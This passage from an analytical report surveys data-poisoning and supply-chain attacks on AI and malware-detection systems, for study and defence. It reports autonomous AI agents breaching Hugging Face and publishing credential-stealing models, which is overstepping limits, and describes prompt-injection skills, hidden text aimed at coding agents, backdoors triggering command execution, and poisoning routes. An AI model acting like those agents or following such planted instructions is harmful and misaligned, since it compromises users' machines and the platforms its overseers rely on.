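A machine-learning project also depends on dozens of software packages, each of which runs with the permissions of whoever installed it. NCSC New Zealand cites an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024 so that installing it also installed a cryptocurrency miner. Attackers also publish packages under names that closely resemble those of popular ones. Ordinary malware scanning suits these threats well because the harmful part is a program.

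Datasets can also contain programs, though they seem safer. Hugging Face's datasets library used to let a dataset include its own Python script, which ran when somebody loaded the data. The platform first required users' explicit consent to run these scripts, then removed support for them in version 4.0.0 of the library in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*.

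A year later, a malicious dataset let an attacker into Hugging Face itself. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, reported that the dataset had exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's processing software, one in a dataset loader and one in the handling of a configuration file. The attacker ran code on a processing machine, stole credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. A follow-up on 27 July, which Elastic summarises, clarified that one weakness had let the attacker read files and the other had let the attacker run code.

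The attacker was an autonomous AI agent system, and in July Hugging Face didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had likely carried out the attack.

This attack worked without any model learning from the data, so it was not data poisoning, though headlines about a "malicious dataset" could suggest it was. Malware can still lead to poisoning, because an intruder with the right credentials could then alter stored training data. Stopping the malicious code therefore also protects the data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

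Fake models have been a more frequent problem. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The repository's loading script downloaded and ran a program that steals information from Windows computers (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

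The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Those numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, so they are weak evidence of how many people ran the script. Hashim's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours* (2026) reports that researchers linked the campaign to six more repositories and a malicious package for JavaScript developers.

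According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found on 24 November 2026 that an AI agent had published a fake language model whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and published the agent's own access key and database password. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved in the campaign. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

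Three days later, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform had found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 put the total at 2,807 as of 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five.

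Two of the models carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Düzgün calls the people who downloaded the models victims, but the program did nothing until somebody ran it, so the number of infected computers may be much lower than the number of downloads. The other three models came with hidden text instead of a harmful program. The text was intended to make a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for its user, download and run one.

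Protect AI's 51,700 and Düzgün's five models out of 3.27 million are counts of different things. Protect AI flagged files that could run code, while Düzgün counted models that somebody had built as attacks. Neither figure is an estimate of how much malware the platform contains.

### Add-ons for AI agents

Hidden text for coding agents doesn't fit neatly into either malware or ordinary data. Neither do *skills*, small add-on packages that teach an AI agent a new task through a page of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent reads the page when needed and follows the instructions, so the text can cause actions on the computer even when the package contains no program.

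OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands and change files. Its users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines at once, analysed more than 3,016 of these skills in *From Automation to Infection*, published in early February 2026. It found that hundreds showed malicious characteristics and that one publisher was responsible for 314 malicious skills.

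VirusTotal examined one of that publisher's skills, which claimed to provide financial data. No antivirus engine flagged it, and the package contained almost no code. Its instructions told the user to download and run a program from elsewhere before starting. On a Mac, this led through two scripts to a known program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which 16 engines recognised as malicious. The engines could identify that program, but not the instructions that sent people to it.

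VirusTotal's language-model scanner, Code Insight, did flag the skill. It reads the instructions as well as any scripts and summarises what the skill would do, such as downloading and running outside code. Reading the content helps here because the dangerous step is in the skill's text. A reader can see without any outside knowledge that a financial data tool shouldn't require an unknown program from a stranger's account.

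Later that month ClawHub began to scan every skill with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, the marketplace computes a hash of the package and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no verdict yet, it uploads the whole package for Code Insight to analyse. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub also repeats the scan every day, in case a harmless skill later turns malicious.

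OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. It said that a skill using natural language to direct an agent "won't trigger a virus signature" and that a carefully written prompt injection won't appear in a threat database. This warning is especially important because a benign verdict from Code Insight is enough for approval, and an attacker can tailor a skill to get that verdict.

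Other companies that sell or publish scanners made similar points in 2026. The security company Snyk found that skills share many attacks with ordinary software packages, including misleading names and malicious setup steps. But packages had no equivalent of prompt injection, and Snyk warned that attacks in natural language evade detection designed for code. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that malicious skills exploit the way an agent interprets language. Cisco states in the documentation for its *Skill Scanner* that the tool's coverage is inherently incomplete and that a scan without findings doesn't guarantee a skill is harmless.

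Estimates of how many skills are malicious depend on the counting method. Researchers who checked the flagged skills by hand found 76 malicious cases on ClawHub in February 2026, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. VirusTotal attributed far more, 314, to one publisher. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey from May, found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of skills. At least eight skills that its researchers had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when they published.

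These scanners look for a dangerous action, whether it appears in a script or in a sentence. A skill for paying suppliers can list a thief's account number without containing any such action. Only somebody who knew the right number could spot the false one, as with the pressure limit in the repair manual.

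## How little poisoned data is enough, and how it gets in

Researchers studying how to poison a language model's pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or several million documents. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe, because few outsiders could write that much text and get it into the training data.

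### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

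The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A poisoned document opened with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. After training, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how random its continuations were. Their measure was *perplexity*. For a text of $n$ tokens with predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

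$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share for the largest model was less than a twentieth of the share for the smallest, yet the attack worked no worse. If anything, it had the least effect on the smallest model, which ended at a rise of about 240 in the charts that Anthropic published, while the others passed 400.

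Smaller experiments gave the same result. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate (here the share of triggered outputs that switched language) depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

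### Why the count can matter more than the share

Clean data sometimes dilutes poison, as it did in the bank's classifier that compared mean scores. It doesn't dilute a backdoor in the same way, probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model can't learn from them what should follow it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some dilution.

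The share matters again if the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in the poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. For a poisoning rate $\epsilon$, they found roughly

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

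where $P$ is perplexity and $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time.

Under the usual smoothness assumptions, $a$ should be 2. A little poison shifts the parameters in proportion to $\epsilon$, and near the best parameter values a small shift does damage only in proportion to its square, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that account for much of what a model learns. As the corpus grows, a saboteur needs more and more poison to do the same general damage, but may not need any more to plant a simple backdoor.

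### What the 250-document result leaves open

A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading ones, and teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy. Souly and colleagues also did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they could not tell whether the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder behaviours such as writing flawed code. Some reports leave out these limits. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, for instance, says that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size".

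Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee that one page would enter the training data could make that page longer. I would be cautious about this argument, since Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, and one long page might supply fewer of them.

### A backdoor that runs commands

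In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor far more harmful than one that produces gibberish. They studied command-line agents, which carry out a user's requests by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

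The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent through three stages of clean post-training, which used sample answers, comparisons of answers, and terminal tasks.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee there might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the poisoning.

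Hu and colleagues gave the agent about 1,000 new prompts for each trigger and let it try each prompt 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of the 32 outputs contained the malicious command. At 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary-looking path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string, averaged over three training runs.

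Counting a prompt as a success if any of its 32 tries succeeds makes sense when an attacker can wait for many users and needs only one success, but it overstates the risk of a single request. Per attempt, the success rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced a success within 32 tries, since $1 - 0.982^{32} \approx 0.44$. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered in a minority of prompts or training runs.

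Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the ordinary-looking path, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Larger models were easier to attack. With the same poison and the same corpus, the final success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

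The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, as a changelog or a forum answer might. At 4 billion parameters, the prose version reached 92.7% and the imitation conversations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training never corrects, whereas clean conversations easily overwrite a memorised reply. The prose version is also much harder for developers to spot than fake conversations.

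Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a separate set of 300 terminal tasks without a trigger, none of the post-trained agents produced the command.

### Do the two studies agree?

Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, across all three model sizes, and the attack failed completely each time. The table shows some of their runs with less poison. Each result comes from a single run, and success again means at least one malicious command in 32 tries.

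| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
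| 4 billion | 100 billion | Ordinary path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |

The 1.4% at 2,500 documents compares with 20.0% in a run from the same series that used the full 0.1% of poisoned data. Cutting the poisoned data to 1/200 of that amount therefore greatly weakened the attack but did not quite end it.

The studies' results differ partly because they count documents of different lengths. Documents in Hu and colleagues' agent study were about 200 tokens each, judging by the shares in the table, while those in Souly and colleagues' gibberish study were about 1,680. So 2,500 documents in the agent study contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 documents in the gibberish study. Even so, this amount reliably produced gibberish in one study and only an occasional command in the other.

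The remaining difference probably comes from the task. An agent has to recall an exact command after three rounds of clean training, in situations that the poisoned data didn't cover. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. They left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and the agent study suggests that they do.

The agent study adds little evidence on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more. Its main experiments gave every model the same corpus and the same poison, so neither quantity varied. The runs with less poison in the 100-billion-token corpus lowered both together. Other runs kept the number fixed while the corpus grew, but the model grew too. With 250 or 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished agents produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts, too few to tell the two explanations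 apart. In the three runs with 50,000 documents, the rate neither stayed similar, as it would if the number mattered, nor fell steadily as the corpus grew, as it would if the share mattered. This is most likely noise, because each setup was run only once, and three otherwise identical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the full 0.1% share ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

There is still solid evidence that simple backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus, but 250 is not a universal threshold. A command that has to survive post-training appears to need many more, and nobody has yet shown whether that number stays constant as the corpus grows.

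### False medical facts

Poisoned medical data can do harm without any trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with medical misinformation. In one experiment, they replaced a million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 anti-vaccine articles, which cost about five dollars to generate. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

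The rise is modest and would not affect every conversation a patient has. But unlike a backdoor, it affects people who ask ordinary questions, and the attacker does not have to supply a trigger later.

### Getting into a web crawl

All these experiments placed the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker first has to get it collected.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two ways to get poisoned data into a training set. One exploits image datasets that are only lists of web addresses with captions, which leave each developer to download the pictures separately. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anybody can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M this way, or roughly 40,000 of its 400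 million pictures, at about 60 dollars.

The second way is to edit sources that developers copy at regular intervals, such as Wikipedia. A false edit made shortly before a copy stays in that copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. According to Souly and colleagues, this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

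Wikipedia is a small part of the web, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections instead, which allow strangers to add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment placed on a web page ends up in a training corpus. It multiplies the chances of passing three steps:

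$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013.$$

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many pretraining datasets. The researchers got the second by replacing real comments in saved copies of pages with their own and running a standard program that extracts the text. They got the third by applying the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset. Simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that were left. Removing duplicates made no difference.

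If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker skipped those pages, about 6,300 comments would be enough, and automated spam could easily post that many.

These figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text than the 250 long documents in the gibberish study. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would have stopped some of the comments. Developers also increasingly have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions survived.

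The team also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on such claims, which favoured one company over a rival, such as one vaccine maker over another. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the favoured answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. With 0.1% poisoned data, this rate rose from 52.5% to 71.5% for the largest model. After clean post-training, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model.

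The effect that remained after post-training shrank as models grew, from 7.4 percentage points at 65 million parameters to 2.6 at 1.3 billion. But in the agent study, larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that post-training includes many general questions and answers, which may pull opinions back to normal, but nothing about a secret trigger. The models also differed in size and training, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

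### Labellers, users and insiders

Developers control post-training data more closely than web text, but they often buy sample answers for it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could get hired as one of these contractors. They add that the feasibility of this route is less studied than that of web poisoning.

Attackers can also poison user feedback when developers train the next model on people's choices between answers. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that a backdoor can be planted this way. Ordinary users have already tried cruder versions of this attack on Tay and Gmail's spam filter.

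An organisation that fine-tunes somebody else's model also takes on the supplier's risks. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Insiders, such as the bank employee who relabels payments, don't have to get past a crawler or a filter. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warns that insiders could make the business consequences much worse, but gives no real example. Such cases may be rare, or companies may keep quiet about them.

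### Documents that a model consults

Attacks on knowledge bases require the smallest amount of poisoned data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that in an experiment called PoisonedRAG, five malicious documents per question were enough to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

The number is small because the search program passes on only the few documents that best match the question. If the attacker's documents match it closely, they can fill most of those places, however many sound documents the collection contains. But each set of documents works for only one question, so the attack has a narrow reach.

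### What real campaigns have achieved

People outside laboratories are already trying to poison AI systems. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect the data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. The group says it wants to damage machine intelligence because it considers the technology a threat to humanity. According to a single anonymous source, its members work for large American AI companies.

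At the launch nobody knew how many sites would join or whether developers would filter the data out. The group wants to make models worse in general. In the experiments by Halder and colleagues, that kind of damage depended on the share of poisoned text, so a few hundred pages would probably achieve nothing.

A Reddit community devoted to poisoning also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post invented stories written as personal accounts, a kind of text that AI developers value. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so this incident resembles knowledge-base poisoning and is not evidence that anybody changed a trained model.

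The same caution applies to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite its sites. A chatbot that cites a page has most likely looked it up while answering, so these citations don't show whether the network has also influenced what models learned in training.

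### The case for doubt

No major model is publicly known to have acquired a backdoor through poisoned web data. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) searched evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a narrower kind of case, in which an attacker had activated a hidden implant to cause large-scale destruction, and found no public example. Developers also filter, deduplicate and rewrite their data, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

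These are good reasons not to panic, but the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. A successful backdoor does nothing until someone supplies the trigger, and the poisoned agents in Hu and colleagues' study looked normal on every ordinary test. If an attacker had planted a backdoor but not yet used it, we probably wouldn't know.

Filters also do little to single out poisoned pages. In the HALFLIFE estimate, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, but they look for poor text, and a false claim can be well written. An attacker can also run the published filters and revise a text until it passes, which removes some of the defender's advantage of acting second.

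The sceptical case is strongest for the largest developers, who have the staff and computing power to clean and test their data. TechRadar points out that hospitals and banks may train on narrower datasets with fewer checks. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records, an attacker has much less text to compete with, and the hospital may have nobody assigned to look for poisoned data.

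## When antivirus verdicts become the training labels

Many developers of malware detectors take their training labels from antivirus engines, usually through VirusTotal. If the engines misclassify a file, the new detector learns from the wrong label.

### How a verdict becomes a label

VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on each file it receives. Anyone can submit a file, and subscribers can download the files together with the verdicts. People who build datasets count the verdicts to get a label. *EMBER2024* labels a file malicious if at least five engines flag it and benign if none does, and it leaves out everything in between. Other datasets use different thresholds. The original EMBER, for example, labelled a file malicious only if at least 40 engines had flagged it.

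Counting works well against ordinary mistakes. Suppose each of 70 engines wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, independently of the others. The chance that five or more flag the same harmless file is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{70}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{70-k} \approx 0.0007,$$

or fewer than one file in a thousand.

This only holds if the engines err independently. *EMBER2024* therefore counts only engines with no known ties, such as a shared licence or owner. But engines from unrelated companies can still recognise the same well-known piece of malware. If somebody puts that piece into a harmless file, a dozen engines may flag it for the same reason, and their agreement is little better evidence than a single verdict.

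Early research on poisoning malware detectors treated the labels as safe. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) warned that security companies train on files uploaded by strangers, but assumed that no attacker could control the verdicts of several independent engines. They therefore studied clean-label backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger in harmless files and later reuses it in malware. With 6,000 such files in the training set, 1% of the total, one type of detector caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger, all of which it would have caught before the attack. This result assumed that the attacker could change any feature. An attacker who had to keep the programs working could change only 17 of 2,351 features and did less damage.

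### Why a scanner and a detector can disagree

An antivirus engine often reacts to a small local pattern, such as a malware signature, whereas a learned detector mostly uses properties of the whole file. Suppose the detector's features are the shares $x_j$ of the 256 possible byte values in a file of $N$ bytes. If somebody changes $m$ bytes, each change lowers one count by one and raises another, so the new shares $x'_j$ satisfy

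$$\sum_{j} |x'_j - x_j| \le \frac{2m}{N}.$$

In a file of a million bytes, changing 20 of them moves the shares by at most 0.00004 in total. If the engine's verdict depends on those 20 bytes, the verdict can flip while the detector's input barely changes.

The altered file then enters the training set with the wrong label and almost the same features as the original. Enough of these near-copies can outweigh the correctly labelled files around them, and the detector will then misjudge the original too. The attacker can't write labels directly, but can submit files that the engines will mislabel.

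### Making harmless apps look malicious

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Trust Under Siege* with AndroVenom, an attack on Android malware detectors. It adds a small, inactive piece of known malware to a harmless app. Many antivirus engines recognise this piece, but common detectors take their features from other parts of the app, so those features don't change.

The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, each with a comment saying it was a research sample. Each was flagged by at least one engine, and by 13 out of 62 on average. As a control, the team unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added piece caused the detections. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 samples at the team's request.

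The team simulated the poisoning step to avoid contaminating public data any further. They trained detectors on about 33,000 apps and tried to make the detectors flag TikTok. To do this, they added slightly different versions of TikTok's features to the training data, all labelled as malware. Five versions, or 0.015% of the training data, were often enough. The table shows how often the attack succeeded over ten runs, depending on how many false alarms the detector's threshold allowed.

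| Detector | Success at 1% false alarms | Success at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, using permissions, function calls and network addresses | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees, same features | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network, same features | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest, using sequences of function calls | 100% | 90% |
| Random forest, using the network of function calls | 100% | 80% |

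The attack works less reliably at the stricter threshold, where the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned versions. TikTok was the only target, so the 0.015% figure may not hold for other apps.

Degrading a detector's overall performance took more poisoned data. When the team mislabelled 328 harmless apps, 1% of the training data, the neural network's detection rate at the stricter threshold fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, though the rates varied widely between runs. The boosted trees' detection rate barely changed, falling from 85.2% to 83.9%.

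The attack Lan and colleagues describe targets people who train new detectors on antivirus engines' verdicts. It doesn't depend on antivirus companies retraining their main engines on public uploads. The live test shows that an attacker can obtain false labels, and the simulation shows what those labels do once they are in a training set. Neither tested whether a real dataset builder would have collected the altered apps.

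### Changing labels in both directions

A more ambitious attack, Bi-Iocane, can also make malware look harmless. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested it on Windows programs with 13 antivirus engines. Against a single engine, it changed the verdict from "malicious" to "benign" for 91% of files on average, by altering less than 0.01% of each file. It changed the verdict from "benign" to "malicious" for 86% of files on average, but that figure excludes three engines for which the researchers found no effective method.

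The team then combined the 13 engines into a simulated version of VirusTotal. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and tried to make newly trained detectors misjudge each one. They tested the attack on eight detectors, which used six kinds of features. It succeeded in 92.08% of cases on average with about 100 poisoned files per target, and in 56.25% with five.

The 100 poisoned files for one target made up only 0.06% of the training data, but targeting all 60 programs required 3.7%. An attacker with many targets would therefore have to get thousands of files into the dataset.

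The simulated service labelled a file malicious if any of its 13 engines flagged it, and benign otherwise. This rule made it harder to pass malware off as benign than to get a harmless program flagged, yet the attack succeeded more often with malware (96.66% of cases) than with harmless programs (87.50%). The researchers say the likely reason is that getting several engines to flag a program required larger changes, which moved its features further from the original's.

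Ordinary testing would barely have revealed the poisoning. On clean files, the detectors' average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Six existing defences didn't help much. The strongest discarded the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious. That was more files than the attacker had added, yet the attack's average success rate was still 82.14%, so most of the poison must have looked less suspicious than many legitimate files.

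Testing the same 60 programs on the real VirusTotal gave a more mixed result. The altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9. Many datasets use a threshold of about ten, so these programs would have counted as malware. Detections of the malicious programs fell from an average of 52.4 to 29.4, but a benign label usually requires few detections or none, so these programs would have kept their correct label.

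It is therefore confirmed that harmless software can be made to look malicious, at least in the labels. Getting malware labelled harmless through VirusTotal remains only a possibility. Yang and colleagues estimate that evading all 70 or so engines would still require only small changes, but they didn't try it.

Scanning a bank's payment table with antivirus software reveals almost nothing about poisoning. In malware detection, however, the engines' verdicts are part of the training data, so scanning is a step in the data pipeline and needs protection like any other step. Running the same engines again would be a poor check, because they would probably repeat their verdicts and seem to confirm any false labels.

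### Detectors that keep retraining

New malware appears so quickly that companies keep collecting files and retraining their detectors. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of 560,000 new samples a day. In their experiment, an attacker adds material from harmless programs to working malware, hoping that the defender's pipeline will accept it as benign. The researchers compared what happened when the pipeline labelled these files wrongly and correctly, but they didn't use antivirus engines for the labelling.

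When the altered files had wrong labels, a poisoning rate of 2.85% cut the share of malware that the retrained detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance stayed stable when the files were labelled correctly, so the harm came only from the wrong labels.

Judging by the other figures, the detector hadn't become much worse at telling malware from harmless files. It scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.22% of the time before the poisoning and 99.18% afterwards. But the score needed for an alarm rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The poison seems mainly to have made the detector less likely to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold would probably recover much of the loss, but the company would first have to notice the problem, and in its own mislabelled data a lower threshold would appear to cause more false alarms.

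Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter made of three models, which examine a file's byte distribution, content and structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but the structure model alone would have caught almost all of these. However, the files that had done the most damage were only lightly altered.

The filter also kept only 84.5% of the clean data. If a company received all 560,000 new samples in a day and its filter rejected clean ones at the same rate, about 87,000 clean samples would be left out or need a closer look. Some of them would be unusual new malware, which the detector most needs to learn about. The results are preliminary and come from 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, so they don't show how the damage from poisoning or the loss of clean data would add up over months of retraining.

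### Would better labels solve the problem?

Dataset builders could combine several sources of labels, wait for verdicts to stop changing, and have people check the results, rather than rely on one quick scan. Each measure helps against different errors.

Requiring more engines to agree would stop some attacks. Under the original EMBER's threshold of 40 engines, the average altered app in AndroVenom and the average altered harmless program in Bi-Iocane would not have counted as malware. But a high threshold also excludes real malware that few engines recognise. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that an average of 13.2 engines flagged samples of RelayNFC, a family of Android malware. That is almost exactly the average for AndroVenom's harmless apps, so the count alone couldn't separate the two.

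Adding sources helps only if they err for different reasons, and two tools that use the same antivirus verdicts can make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues compared two popular tools that derive the name of a malware family from these verdicts. In 25.38% of the samples that both tools named, they agreed with each other but contradicted the name in expert reports. Classifiers reached more than 96% accuracy with the experts' names but about 60% when trained on names derived from antivirus verdicts. These errors are about which family a malicious file belongs to, not whether it is malicious.

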